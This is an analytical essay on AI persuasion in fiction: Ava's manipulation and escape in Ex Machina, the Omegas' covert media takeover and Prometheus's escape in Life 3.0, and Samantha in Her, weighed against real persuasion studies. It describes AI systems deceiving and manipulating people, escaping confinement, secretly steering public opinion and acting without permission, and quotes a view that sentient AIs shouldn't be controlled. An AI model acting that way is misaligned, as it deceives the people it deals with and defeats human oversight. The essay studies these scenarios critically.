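Nathan also makes many mistakes. He tells Caleb about the erasure, gets drunk with the keycard on him, and lets Kyoko wander. He never gets the power fault repaired because he thinks the house contains too many secrets to let the installers back in. Even after hearing Caleb's plan, he assumes it will happen on the night Caleb named.

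In Den of Geek's *Oscar Isaac & Alicia Vikander Talk Ex Machina, Mankind’s AI Destiny*, the interviewer asks Isaac, who plays Nathan, why such a clever man hadn't installed a kill switch. Isaac replies that Nathan isn't looking for control and wants to build something smart enough to escape. That explains why Nathan lets Ava try. It fits less well with Nathan's horror when the doors open, which suggests that he expected to watch an attempt and stop it in time.

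In the seventh session Ava asks Caleb to stay where he is. She repairs herself with an arm and skin from the older robots, dresses, and leaves with Nathan's card. The glass door locks behind her, trapping Caleb inside, and she ignores his shouting. The helicopter that has come to collect him takes her instead. The film ends with her among the crowds at a city intersection.

### What Nathan arranged

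Nathan picked Caleb for Ava to win over. She befriends him, finds a way to talk to him in private, turns him against Nathan and tells him she wants him.

Nathan first claims that he chose Caleb as the most talented coder in the company, but on the last evening he admits that Caleb is only "pretty good". He picked Caleb based on Caleb's search history, which showed a good kid with a moral compass. Caleb adds that he also had no family and no girlfriend. When Caleb asks whether Ava's face was designed from his pornography searches, Nathan doesn't deny it.

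In *Old Answers to New Questions*, a review for psychologists, Roess (2016) points out that a test like this needs a second player who will take a risk to do what he thinks is right. Roess finds the method of choosing him more worrying than the robot. A personality profile built from innocent searches may leave someone far more open to manipulation than the embarrassing facts that defenders of privacy tend to worry about. In the Scientific American interview, Garland recalled that someone involved in financing the film had no problem with the walking, talking robot but doubted that audiences would believe a mobile phone could collect so much data.

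In Gizmodo's *Director Alex Garland Explains Why Ex Machina Is So Disturbingly Sexy*, Garland said that Nathan deliberately presents himself as a violent, predatory bully so that Caleb will feel he has to rescue Ava. He left open whether Nathan is inventing this persona or exaggerating his real character. In one scene, Caleb watches on a silent monitor as Nathan tears up Ava's drawing. Nathan later explains that he did it partly to hide that he was planting a camera, and partly so that Ava could use it as proof of his cruelty and of her love for Caleb.

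Alex Acks, reviewing the film for Strange Horizons, described it as a chess game between Ava and Nathan with Caleb as their pawn. But for most of the week Nathan helps Ava, because his behavior in the evenings confirms her claim to Caleb that he is a cruel liar.

### Superhuman persuasion, or an easy target?

Ava has some abilities that no human has. Nathan taught her to read and copy faces by secretly switching on the world's phone cameras and microphones, and he built her mind from Blue Book's record of how people search. The New Statesman's interviewer therefore described her as an aggregate of all of us, or at least of what we type into a search engine. She can detect a lie about a favourite colour, which most people could not do.

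But Ava doesn't do much with these abilities. Anybody could see that Caleb is attracted to her. When she tells him that his micro-expressions show discomfort, he says he's not sure you'd call them micro. She asks a lonely man about his childhood, shares a secret with him and runs down his other friends, as ordinary con artists do.

Ava's persuasion counts as superhuman only if the best human persuaders would do clearly worse in her position. Suppose Nathan had locked up a talented actress instead, given her a face designed to please Caleb and six long conversations with him, and behaved like a monster every evening. She would very likely have succeeded. She would even have had one advantage over Ava, because Caleb would have known she could suffer.

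Caleb is perceptive. He works out that there was no lottery, wonders if the blackouts are staged, and asks Nathan outright whether he programmed Ava to flirt as a distraction, like a magician's attractive assistant. None of this protects him, partly because Nathan lies in reply, assuring him that Ava isn't pretending to like him. Caleb can't check with anyone else, because Nathan won't let him use the phone and has had him sign a secrecy agreement.

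Much of what persuades Caleb to help Ava is true. Nathan has lied to him, has locked up earlier robots and means to wipe Ava's memory. Someone who believed that Ava was conscious would have a good reason to free her even if she had never flirted with anyone. In *Life 3.0*, by contrast, Steve acts on the false belief that his dead wife has come back.

Caleb asks Nathan why he gave Ava a sexuality when she could have been a grey box. A grey box would have been a useful control, because if it had talked Caleb into changing the locks, only its words could have persuaded him. Nathan's experiment has one subject and no control group, so nobody can tell how much Caleb was swayed by Ava's conversation and how much by her face, Nathan's behaviour or his own loneliness.

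### What the real test proves

On the last evening, Caleb asks what the real test was, and Nathan says it was Caleb. Nathan compares Ava to a rat in a maze with one way out. He says that to escape she would have to use "self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality, empathy", and that she used them all, which he considers "true AI".

Nathan doesn't say that Ava is conscious. Plot summaries often report that he does, including the one above the transcript on Scraps from the Loft. But he speaks of consciousness earlier in the week, when he describes the test that turns out to be a cover story. The actors understood the film this way too. Isaac told Den of Geek that Ava is clearly conscious from the moment you meet her, so something else must be under test. Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, said in the same interview that Nathan already knows he has made something conscious.

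Nathan's conclusion about intelligence is reasonable, even though he made the task easy. Ava pursues a goal for a week, adjusts to a man she has just met and discovers how to black out the house, which Nathan apparently didn't foresee. His list of her abilities is a little too long. He built in the sexuality himself. Empathy can mean working out what someone feels or caring about it, and she needed only the first, which good swindlers also have. Self-awareness is just as ambiguous. To plan an escape, a machine has to keep track of where it is and what might happen to it, but perhaps it could do that without feeling anything.

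Ava's success in winning over Caleb doesn't show that she is conscious, for a reason Caleb gives on the second day. Playing chess against a computer shows whether it makes good moves, but not whether it knows that it is playing chess. Ava could likewise seduce a programmer without knowing that she is doing so. On the last evening, Nathan asks Caleb whether they ever got past the chess problem, then changes the subject to whether Ava was pretending.

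Garland doesn't think appearing conscious is enough either. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Alex Garland* episode in March 2020, he said that people could easily build something they knew wasn't conscious and make it seem conscious very convincingly. He called humans particularly bad judges because they are "empathy machines" who suspect their own computers of malice.

Garland's evidence for Ava's sentience is a moment that he believes nobody had noticed. Just before she leaves the building, with nobody watching, she looks over her shoulder and smiles. Garland thinks the best sign of someone's inner state is a smile that is only for themselves, and he regards this one as the answer to the test. It is better evidence than anything she shows Caleb, since by then she has no one left to win over, but it isn't proof. Nathan trained her face on millions of human faces, and she might smile on reaching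 a goal without feeling anything.

Roess objects to the test on moral grounds, arguing that by making deceit a requirement for passing, Nathan guaranteed that any machine that passed would be amoral, much like himself. This goes too far, because plenty of decent people would lie to a kidnapper. Nathan can infer only that Ava will deceive someone when the alternative is having her memory wiped. But Roess is right that Nathan could never have discovered a more scrupulous machine this way, because such a machine would have stayed in its room and he would have judged it unintelligent.

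### Did she mean it?

Nathan offers Caleb three possibilities: Ava might really like him, she might be unable to like anyone and merely produce the right behaviour, or she might be pretending. The third is the most insulting to Caleb, but it assumes Ava understands a good deal, since to fake affection deliberately she has to know what affection is and what he will do if he believes it is real.

Garland was careful not to settle on screen whether Ava is conscious. Domhnall Gleeson, who plays Caleb, told HeyUGuys that Garland often used the word "mystery" and asked the actors to maintain it. Vikander had to make up her own mind, as she explained in Grantland's *Alex Garland Is Not God*.

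In the original ending, the film cut to Ava's point of view as she talked to the helicopter pilot, with no ordinary sound, only pulses and signs of recognition. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*, Isaac recalled that this was where you thought she had been lying all along, though he added that experiencing the world differently doesn't mean she isn't conscious. Garland shot the scene but cut it because, he said, too many people already took Ava for a cold, bad robot, and it would have encouraged them. He has never liked the idea that she lacks empathy, and thinks she may well have felt it for Kyoko. Even if she felt none for Caleb, that wouldn't show that she lacks it altogether.

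The best evidence that Ava was faking her affection for Caleb is that she leaves him locked in when she escapes. This isn't conclusive, because people do abandon those they are fond of when they are frightened enough, but any fondness she had wasn't enough to make her let him out.

Garland told Robinson (2015), in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina’s questions*, that he imagined Ava as having no unconscious motives, so that if you asked why she was angry or scared, she could simply tell you. She would presumably also know how much of her flirting was real, whereas a human who flirts to get something may half fall in love and never be sure afterwards.

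If Ava's feelings for Caleb were real, she didn't deceive him about them, but she could still have manipulated him. Sincere people often play on one another's weaknesses. A mother who truly can't bear her son moving abroad may cry just as he picks up the phone to accept the job. Even if Ava adored Caleb, she was using his loneliness when she told him she hoped he was watching her at night.

Ava tells Caleb that Nathan can't be trusted and that she may be switched off. Both would give him a good reason to help her even if she felt nothing for him, and both are honest arguments whatever her motive for making them. Her clearest deception comes in the sixth session, when Caleb describes how the two of them will walk out together and she doesn't correct him. Even then, she might not have decided yet to leave without him.

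### Warning, jailbreak or satire

Garland said on the podcast that people's reactions depended heavily on what they brought to the film. Many saw an evil robot who murders two men and escapes. The reviewer in Singularity Weblog's *Ex Machina Film Review* wondered whether humans will be able to control technologies that may not have our best interests in mind. Scientific American's interviewer put a similar reading to Garland, that we won't be able to control AIs if we create them. Garland replied that he meant instead that if AIs are sentient, they have rights and people *shouldn't* try to control them.

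Alex Garland told journalists "I'm with Ava" in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*. From her point of view, there is a frightening jailer, and then the jailer's friend, who may or may not be trustworthy, turns up. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, he said her actions seem much more reasonable if you see her as "a woman in a glass box". When Robinson asked where the hope was in what is ultimately a horror film, Garland answered that the horror is with the people.

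Caleb's fate is a problem for this reading. *Are you a good person?*, a student essay in Confluence, observes that viewers forgive Ava for killing her oppressor but not for abandoning her ally. In her defence, Caleb works for Nathan, has watched her through the cameras and is the only living person she has met who knows she is a machine. He had also planned to leave Nathan locked inside the house. But none of this explains why she couldn't have sent somebody to let Caleb out the next day.

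Roess thinks that Ava's leaving Caleb is bad strategy as well as bad behaviour. He treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When people play it repeatedly, cooperating with those who cooperate, and sometimes forgiving those who don't, generally beats exploiting everyone. He argues that an AI as capable as Ava would know this and keep her only ally. But that result depends on the players meeting again. Caleb makes his move first and can't take it back, and Ava doesn't intend to see him again. Roess's case would be stronger if he noted that she runs on batteries and may soon need an engineer.

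The film can be both a warning and a jailbreak story. Ava may have had every right to leave, but Nathan still lost control of a machine that could outwit him, and he died. Anyone who keeps a machine like this without knowing whether it is sentient risks both wronging it and being fooled by it. Garland allows for some of this. Asked on the podcast what Ava would be like as president of the United States, he said that nothing in her leans towards badness, but that she came into the world imprisoned by humans, and he wasn't sure she would be a great president. *Ex Machina* ends at the point where a takeover could begin, but nothing in it shows that Ava wants such power, and her one stated ambition is to watch people cross the road.

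Another group of critics thinks the film is mainly about men. The Conversation's *Ex Machina is less a movie about the nature of AI* states its argument in its title. The New Statesman's interviewer told Garland that he seemed to be taking apart two male fantasies. Nathan sees himself as a creator-god and expects a female machine to be subservient, while Caleb sees himself as a knight in shining armour. Neither considers that Ava might have an inner life he can't see. Garland similarly told Gizmodo that her sexuality is one of several obstacles that keep Caleb and the audience from asking what she is thinking.

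This reading also best explains why the manipulation works. Caleb's weakness is that he sees himself as a rescuer. He asks Nathan what will become of Ava and wonders whether she loves him, but he never seems to ask what she will want once she is out and no longer needs him.

Critics disagree about whether Garland criticises these fantasies or indulges them. The New Statesman's interviewer complained that the women appear naked while the men keep their trousers on. Garland answered that adding naked men out of nervousness would undermine the point, which was to show the inequality. The reviewer in Ms. Magazine's *How Ex Machina Fails to be Radical* had hoped for a real critique of sexism but found a film in which the males are human and the females are sex machines. Reverse Shot's *The Right to Choose* allowed that the film may count as feminist, but largely because so few stories explore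 what women want beyond sex and romance. The Claremont Review of Books reviewer thought feminist sympathy for Ava was misdirected, given what she does.

In Review Online's 2015 review of *Ex Machina* called Ava a "fembot fatale of sorts", characterised only by her use of sex as a weapon. That is fair for the third session, but in the second and fourth she relies on friendship and shared secrets, and in the fifth mostly on Caleb's conscience and her fear of being switched off.

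Garland most often says the film is about consciousness, and about how much of the consciousness we see in others is our own projection. In Britt's *Ex Machina Writer/Director Alex Garland Talks Robots, Consciousness and Jackson Pollock*, he describes a scene he had to cut. Nathan buys a Jackson Pollock painting for $60 million, has it copied down to the microscopic level, shuffles the two and destroys one without knowing which. Garland leaned towards thinking it wouldn't matter if robots became similarly indistinguishable from humans. This is a little at odds with the importance he gives to Ava's private smile, which would matter only if there were a difference to detect.

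Alex Garland has never offered the plot as a forecast. On a podcast he called it a thought experiment about four people in a house, and said it doesn't stand up if you ask who made the robot's parts and whether they knew what the parts were for. He doesn't share the fear of AI that the film stirs up in others. He thinks the AI films of that period came out of anxiety about technology companies, which know a great deal about us while we hardly understand their products. That anxiety is more about Nathan than Ava, because Nathan could find the right man for her by looking through people's searches.

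## Life 3.0: persuasion through a media empire

The Omegas in *Life 3.0* have to win over most of the world's voters, while Ava has to win over only one man, and Tegmark gives them many years and a great deal of money to do it. Their chief executive picked them for their talent and idealism, and they believe that if they don't build a superintelligent AI first, somebody less idealistic will.

### From piecework to cartoons

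The Omegas start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are away on a company retreat. At first it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems, but it is much faster, and it spends the day redesigning itself. That evening they put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for tasks such as transcribing recordings. They have already opened thousands of accounts there in the names of invented people. For every dollar they pay Amazon for computing time, they earn more than two from the tasks, and since customers pay within about eight hours, they can double their money three times a day. They stop at about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention.

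The Omegas then look for something more profitable. In Tegmark (2017), some of them remember that the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions on the stock market, but new regulations have limited that option. Computer games could soon earn them $10 billion. However, a game has to run on the customer's own machine, and a security specialist on the team points out that nobody could be sure what else a program written by Prometheus would do there. The Omegas choose films because people can understand a film by watching it, so the team doesn't expect one to help Prometheus escape.

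Prometheus learns to make films by studying them. It can watch a two-hour film and read the reviews in about a minute, and after a few hundred films it is good at predicting how different audiences will react. On Sunday night the Omegas watch its first cartoon with beer and popcorn. They laugh at the jokes, and some of them forget that Prometheus made it and tear up at the end.

Their website opens the following Friday with three animated series. The first episode of each is free and the rest cost 49 cents. The company is earning $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. If all of that came from full-price episodes, customers would be buying about 200 million a day, roughly one for every 37 people alive in 2017.

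The company claims to buy most of this material from independent producers in places such as Yakutsk, which few journalists will bother to visit. It also hires real screenwriters, who know nothing about Prometheus. Prometheus writes research reports too, which the Omegas give to engineers at several sites, presenting them as the work of colleagues elsewhere. Companies that the Omegas secretly own are soon selling better batteries and cheaper solar panels and testing a cancer drug. Over the following years, robots replace most workers in manufacturing, farming, shops and several other industries.

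### Trust first, steering later

Within a year of starting Prometheus, the Omegas add news channels, which are free to watch, carry no advertisements and lose money on purpose. High salaries attract excellent reporters, who expose local scandals. The channels also pay members of the public for stories and are usually the first to break one. Prometheus often finds these stories by monitoring the internet, but the channels credit them to citizen journalists.

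In a politically divided country, the Omegas run a separate channel for each faction and make the channels appear to have different owners. Where they can, they buy a channel the faction already trusts, using intermediaries, and then improve it. Where the government censors the news, they do as it asks, under the secret motto "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth". Prometheus advises them on which politicians to present in a good light and whom to bribe.

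The separate channels deal with people's tendency to discount what the other political side tells them. A conservative who would switch off a liberal channel may keep watching a conservative one as it gradually becomes milder, without knowing that the same people own both.

About two years in, the Omegas are trusted enough to begin what Nautilus's excerpt calls the persuasion phase. Their channels run touching stories about the country's traditional enemies and investigate who profits from stirring up hatred. Blockbuster films show nuclear war starting by accident. Scientists who want smaller arsenals get plenty of airtime to discuss new studies funded by organisations that have received large donations from new technology companies.

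The most original tool, the "persuasion sequence," comes out of the Omegas' online courses. Prometheus can work out what somebody already knows and find the quickest way to teach them something new while keeping them eager to continue. A persuasion sequence applies this ability to opinions through a series of videos. Each one shifts the viewer's views a little and makes them want to watch another on a related topic, which is likely to convince them further. The series can therefore lead viewers in small steps to a conclusion they would have rejected at the start.

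To calm a conflict between two countries, for example, the Omegas release separate documentaries in each that give a more balanced history of how the conflict began. News items explain who on the viewer's own side gains from keeping it going. Likeable characters from the other country start to appear in popular shows.

Everything in these documentaries may be true, and good teachers also plan lessons so that each leads to the next. But the Omegas deceive viewers about who is teaching them and why. They hide that they own the channels, present allies as rivals, and choose what to teach according to a plan they never announce. A viewer who discovered this might still agree that nuclear war is worth preventing, but would probably want to reconsider some of the channels' other lessons.

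Those other things include most of the Omegas' political programme, which has seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders, and socially responsible companies. The slogans' hidden purpose is to weaken everyone else who holds power. Democracy gives a media empire more influence over who governs. Socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide. The other five weaken the state directly.

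The mix of policies also makes the programme hard to oppose. The Omegas have taken over most of the traditional right's slogans, although the tax cuts mainly help its supporters' high-tech competitors. The traditional left dislikes the cuts in social services but is delighted by the military cuts, and has to admit that the services have improved now that companies provide them.

Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides in one country after another. Hardly anyone knows that Prometheus chose which people to groom as candidates. The Omegas' companies then set up the Humanitarian Alliance, officially to coordinate their charitable projects. As tax cuts shrink national budgets, the Alliance's budget grows until it far exceeds those of all governments combined, and many people feel more loyal to it than to their own country. It gradually becomes a world government. The few dictators and others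 who resist violently fall in carefully planned coups or mass uprisings.

### Who is taking over?

Humans do the manipulating in this story. Prometheus stays in its room without an internet connection, and the Omegas decide what to do with the films and plans it produces. Tegmark describes the story as a scenario in which humans use superintelligence to take over the world. Some coverage nevertheless attributes the takeover or the manipulation to the AI. Nautilus subtitled its excerpt "How AI might take over the world", Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* attributes the takeover to the "AI colossus Prometheus", and the reviewer in New Left Review wrote that Prometheus manipulates electoral politics.

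There is some support for this reading. In its first week Prometheus gives the Omegas a detailed plan for their business empire, and they come to treat it as a perfect oracle. They are approving plans that they couldn't have made and may not be able to judge. They are also much more careful about its code than about its advice and films. They won't sell its games because they can't tell what the programs might do, but they trust its films because anyone can follow the plot. Yet people can follow a film's plot without knowing how it will affect an audience. Prometheus had a good opportunity to influence its makers on that first Sunday night, if it wanted to.

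Tegmark says he doesn't know what the Omegas want to do with the world once they control it. He asks readers to suppose that their chief executive secretly had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's. Prometheus could read every email and listen to every phone call for him. The executive could also require everyone to wear a bracelet that reports where they are and what they say, and injects poison if they try to take it off. The earlier events wouldn't have to change, because the same voters would have elected the same candidates. Even a well-meaning chief executive might become corrupt, or lose Prometheus to armed agents who raid the building and may not work for the government they claim to represent.

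In the fourth chapter, Tegmark tells the story again with Prometheus acting for itself. After escaping with the unwitting help of Steve, the widowed Omega, Prometheus has no money or staff and runs on hacked computers. It earns its first million within a day on Mechanical Turk, then sells the computer games that the Omegas were afraid to release. The games bring in $250 million in the first week and secretly use a fifth of each player's processing power for Prometheus's own work.

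Prometheus also hires people, most importantly as the public faces of its companies. They think they work for large organisations, but it is simulating almost everyone they meet by video, from the interviewer who hires them to the members of the board. Meanwhile it fills the internet with articles, user comments, product reviews, research papers and YouTube videos, until it has "dominated the global conversation".

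The Omegas' news channels influence people by making a few sources good enough to trust. Here Prometheus imitates the crowd instead, so it also reaches people who distrust the news and prefer to see what ordinary people think. It doesn't have to convert its spokespeople to any cause, because they are doing a paid job and are mistaken about who employs them.

But persuasion matters less to the outcome in this version, and Tegmark doesn't mention slogans or elections. Prometheus becomes unstoppable by building self-sufficient robot factories in uranium mines that nobody knows about, after which public opinion hardly matters. The Omegas could also have moved faster. Tegmark notes that a chief executive who cared less about winning elections could have had Prometheus design weapons that his opponents didn't even understand. The plot includes a long persuasion campaign largely because the Omegas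 want approval and are afraid to let Prometheus build things for itself.

The two versions also call for different precautions. If the danger is a small group with a machine that nobody else has, laws on media ownership, competition and government inspection might help. Those laws would do much less against a Prometheus that had already escaped. Its owners' good intentions would not help much either, because Tegmark says that it causes trouble by being competent and not fully sharing people's goals. A reader who knows only the opening story could conclude, as the Omegas do, that the important thing is for the right people to build such a machine first.

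Mind Matters complains that Tegmark doesn't try to explain why Prometheus would want anything or have a plan. In the opening story, Prometheus doesn't need to want anything, because the Omegas do. In the later version, it pursues a goal they gave it, and Tegmark uses the analogy of the kindergartners' prison to explain why that goal would lead it to escape.

### What the campaign depends on

The Omegas' campaign of persuasion works only if their films and news are better than anyone else's and people keep trusting the channels after the Omegas start using them to steer opinion. Small changes of opinion also have to add up to landslides. The Omegas' role has to stay secret, and nobody else can have a similar AI.

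Several reviewers doubted that Prometheus could become so good at making films. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Robin Hanson objects to the idea that Prometheus could first become generally intelligent and then pick up particular skills with little data or hardware. He points out that humans mostly learn specific skills and are famously bad at applying them elsewhere. New Left Review's reviewer thought that many AI researchers would question whether a machine without a body could learn about our world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since learned a great deal about the world from text, which weakens that doubt.

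Mind Matters questions whether "dogma-tainment" would be so popular. It probably wouldn't be, but the Omegas spend about two years entertaining and informing people before they start to persuade them in earnest, and even then they put the politics inside stories that people want to watch anyway.

It is much less certain that a large audience can be turned into votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by methods such as post, telephone or home visits, and researchers compared those voters' choices with the choices of people the campaign left alone. The average effect on which candidate Americans supported in general elections was zero. Their best guess for the effect of television and online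 advertising is also zero, though they had less evidence.

Campaigns did sometimes change minds many months before a general election, but the effect wore off before people voted. Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters eventually hear the arguments on both sides and fall back on their party. Campaigning works better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply choose their usual party.

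The Omegas change the conditions that make persuasion by leaflet so difficult. They own both the channel a voter trusts and the channels that might have answered it, so they partly control the competing arguments. They also choose candidates and supply parties with a programme. Kalla and Broockman say explicitly that their results don't cover the effects of media coverage or of a candidate's qualities or positions, and the Omegas rely mostly on these.

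Prometheus could also find out which voters were open to persuasion. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe early experiments that the canvassing organisation Working America ran to find such voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing whom to visit from polls and intuition. An AI with a channel in every home could run such experiments constantly. But Kalla and Broockman warn in their longer paper that the method finds persuadable groups only in some elections, so Prometheus might not always have a group to target.

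Italy has a real case that somewhat resembles the Omegas' plan. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied Mediaset, the private television network that Silvio Berlusconi built up in the 1980s. It showed almost nothing but light entertainment and films until it introduced news programmes in 1991. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. About half of Italians could receive a good Mediaset signal in 1985 and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990, so the researchers could compare places that got the channels early with similar places that got them late. They used differences in reception caused by terrain, which should have been unrelated to local politics.

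Early access to Mediaset added about one percentage point to the vote for Berlusconi's party, and the effect lasted for five elections, until 2008. One point can decide a close election but is far too little to produce a landslide. The effect was close to ten points among people who first received the channels before the age of ten or from 55 onwards, the age groups that watched the most television. The whole country had the channels by the time Berlusconi entered politics, so these figures reflect only a few extra years of viewing, and the full effect of the network may have been larger.

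The effects were also hard to direct toward a particular party. People who had watched Mediaset as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and were less interested in politics, which the researchers think made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. In 2013 the advantage for Berlusconi's party disappeared, and the places with early access gave extra support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party, instead. Early exposure to Mediaset seems to have made viewers more open to a style of politics that other parties could adopt. However, Berlusconi reportedly had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993, so the entertainment wasn't designed to win votes. A superintelligence trying to win votes might do much better, but we can't estimate how much better from the Italian results.

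They do give some support to the idea that viewers can keep trusting a channel that steers their opinions. Older viewers became attached to Mediaset through its entertainment and were more likely to watch its news once it introduced some, even though the news was strongly biased towards Berlusconi. But the Omegas are attempting something harder, because they want each faction's channel to become kinder to the other side. A viewer who tunes in to hear how wicked the enemy is may switch to an angrier channel. In the story, rivals can't compete with a news service that is free and has almost unlimited money, and many of them sell up. That would work on a television network, but someone broadcasting from a webcam needs very little funding and may benefit from having fewer competitors.

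The secret seems unlikely to last. The Omegas employ many people who don't know what they are part of, including some of the world's best investigative reporters. A single document showing that two supposedly hostile channels had the same owner would give both audiences reason to feel cheated. Tegmark concedes that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be challenging even with the technology of 2017, and that AI may make it harder. His narrator also mentions that networks usually sold their channels to a consortium that "later turned out" to belong to the Omegas, so at least some of the secret does come out. Tegmark doesn't describe how viewers reacted. Perhaps too many of them depended on the Omegas' companies by then to object.

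Hanson focuses on the lack of competitors. Nobody else in the story is close to having a similar AI, whereas technology has mostly advanced gradually, with leading teams only modestly ahead. He agrees that a team could stay in front if it found a way to grow fast enough, but says this doesn't show that any team is likely to find one. Tegmark doesn't claim that it is likely, but he thinks such extreme scenarios are worth studying unless we can convince ourselves that they are extremely unlikely.

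Tegmark also concedes that the Omegas' profits depend on a monopoly on their technology. If other companies had software that could do the tasks on Mechanical Turk, competition would drive the price down to almost nothing, and the same would happen to the Omegas' other products. Much of their political campaign's power also comes from this monopoly. Without enormous profits, the Omegas couldn't afford to give away the best news service in the world. And if their rivals had similar AIs, some would use them to make persuasive films for the other side, and voters would again hear competing arguments.

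### Votes and wages

The Omegas' companies also spend a significant part of their profits hiring people for community projects, including schools, health care, care for the elderly and housing. Prometheus works out which jobs would be most rewarding for the workers and the community at the least cost. Local people generally agree that the projects are long overdue, and the companies give local politicians generous donations and make sure they get some of the credit. Support for a universal basic income collapses because the companies are in effect already providing one.

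Tegmark explains the goodwill with simple arithmetic. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world's population earned only about 4 per cent of world income, so doubling their income would cost another 4 per cent. With annual world output of around $80 trillion in 2017, that is roughly $3.2 trillion a year. The media company's $100 million a day comes to about $37 billion a year, or little more than 1 per cent of that cost. Most of the money would therefore have to come from the batteries, drugs and robots.

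Someone who votes for a party because companies friendly to it built a clinic and gave her a job has a good reason for her vote, and no one needed to manipulate her with videos. But she doesn't know that the people paying her may also own the robots that took her previous job. The companies often hire workers whom their own products displaced, and so earn gratitude for solving a problem they caused.

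Without persuasion, the Omegas' inventions and jobs would still make them very rich and probably very popular. But governments could tax them, break them up or seize their technology, and would have good reason to if they realised that one hidden group owned so much. Persuasion helps prevent this. The slogans help shrink the state, the groomed candidates run what is left of it, and the false owners and cover stories hide how much the group owns. Persuasion is therefore important to the plot, but the Omegas also use wages, better services, bribes and, at the end, coups.

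### The reviews

According to Undark, *Science*, *Nature* and quite a few newspapers reviewed *Life 3.0* favourably. Publishers Weekly called it an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer". Some favourable reviewers were more interested in the rest of the book than in its opening. Dan Falk's review in Undark, for example, discusses robot judges, consciousness and the long-term future but never mentions the Omegas.

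Hanson complained that a 350-page book ought to argue in detail for its assumption that future AI will behave so differently from earlier technology. The reviewer for New Left Review was more hostile, calling the story "Asimov-esque" and saying the book had more detail about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, let alone their role in global capitalism. The complaint about capitalism is slightly unfair to the opening story, in which a private company undercuts its competitors, buys up the press and replaces the state. But Tegmark makes the company's rule remarkably pleasant for most people, and says little about how its workers might bargain with it.

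The historian Yuval Noah Harari, reviewing the book in the Guardian, thought Tegmark was worrying about the wrong kind of AI. In the passages that Mind Matters quotes, he argues that "rather crude and dumb AI" will transform society long before any superintelligence appears, because it will be able to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires. He expects hordes of bots that can "press our emotional buttons better than our mother" and use this to sell us things, which he suggests might lead to "apocalypse by shopping". He also thinks that once an algorithm knows you better than you know yourself, democratic elections and free markets become obsolete.

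Harari's step from knowing people to controlling them is too quick. Mothers know a great deal about their teenage children and often still can't change how they behave. The field experiments also suggest that campaigns struggle to change how people vote, even with plenty of data about them. But his version needs far fewer assumptions than Tegmark's, since it doesn't require a secret team, a monopoly or a superintelligence. Competition might not offer much protection against it. Rival parties' messages can offset each other because the parties compete for the same votes, but ten companies all urging people to buy things may well get them to buy more.

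## Attachment and recruited helpers in other stories

Harari's bots appeal to people's emotions to sell them things. Samantha, the talking operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), appeals to the same emotions with no apparent plan to profit. She and her user, Theodore Twombly, fall in love, and by the end she is having hundreds of other love affairs at the same time. She never tries to gain power over anyone. The film is about influence through attachment, an emotional bond strong enough that a person seeks another's company and suffers when it stops.

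### In love with an operating system

In the script of *Her* (Jonze, 2011), Theodore works for a company, writing personal letters for its customers. He has written Roger's love letters to Rachel since the couple met eight years ago, and in the first one he mentioned her crooked tooth, which he had noticed in a photograph. The letters come out of the printer in imitation handwriting. Theodore therefore already earns his living by expressing affection on request, and his colleagues admire him for it.

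In *Her*, Theodore is lonely and in the middle of a divorce when he sees an advertisement for OS ONE, which Elements Software calls "a consciousness" as well as an operating system. During installation, a program asks him whether he is social or anti-social, remarks on the hesitation in his voice, and asks about his relationship with his mother. He complains that when he tells his mother about his life, her reaction is usually about herself. The program cuts him off and starts Samantha, who is cheerful, funny and very interested in him. She has just chosen her name from a book of 180,000 names, which she read in two hundredths of a second. Within minutes she asks to look through his hard drive, and he agrees.

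Samantha tidies Theodore's email, proofreads his letters and talks him into going on a blind date. After the date goes badly, he and Samantha become a couple. Later she picks out his best letters and sends them in his name, without asking him, to a publisher he likes. The publisher accepts them and Theodore is thrilled, though nobody seems to ask permission from Roger and Rachel, a couple whose letters he writes for work.

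Then one day he can't reach her, and he runs out of his office in a panic and falls over in the street. She had only shut down for an upgrade, and had emailed him about it. Sitting on the subway steps, he asks whether she talks to anyone else while she is talking to him. She is talking to 8,316 others at that moment, and is in love with 641. Soon afterwards all the operating systems leave together for a place she says would be hard to explain.

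### Can it be manipulation if nobody means any harm?

Manipulation can be well-intentioned. A woman who fakes chest pains to get her stubborn husband into a clinic, where a doctor can examine him, is manipulating him for his own good. It is less clear whether someone can exploit a weakness without meaning to. A man who notices that you are lonely and acts more charming because of it is exploiting your loneliness, but a man who is charming to everybody isn't, even if you like him more because you are lonely.

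Samantha falls somewhere between these two men. *This Endless Space between the Words* (Troy Jollimore, 2015) discusses a quarrel in which Theodore asks her why she sighs when she speaks. She supposes it is an affectation, perhaps one she picked up from him, because that is how people talk. He replies that people need oxygen and she isn't a person. She doesn't seem to have adopted the sigh as a trick, but it helps him imagine that he is talking to a woman with a body. A system that learns from people's reactions could acquire hundreds of such habits and keep the ones that work, without anybody planning it. That may not count as manipulation, but the user would be just as vulnerable to it.

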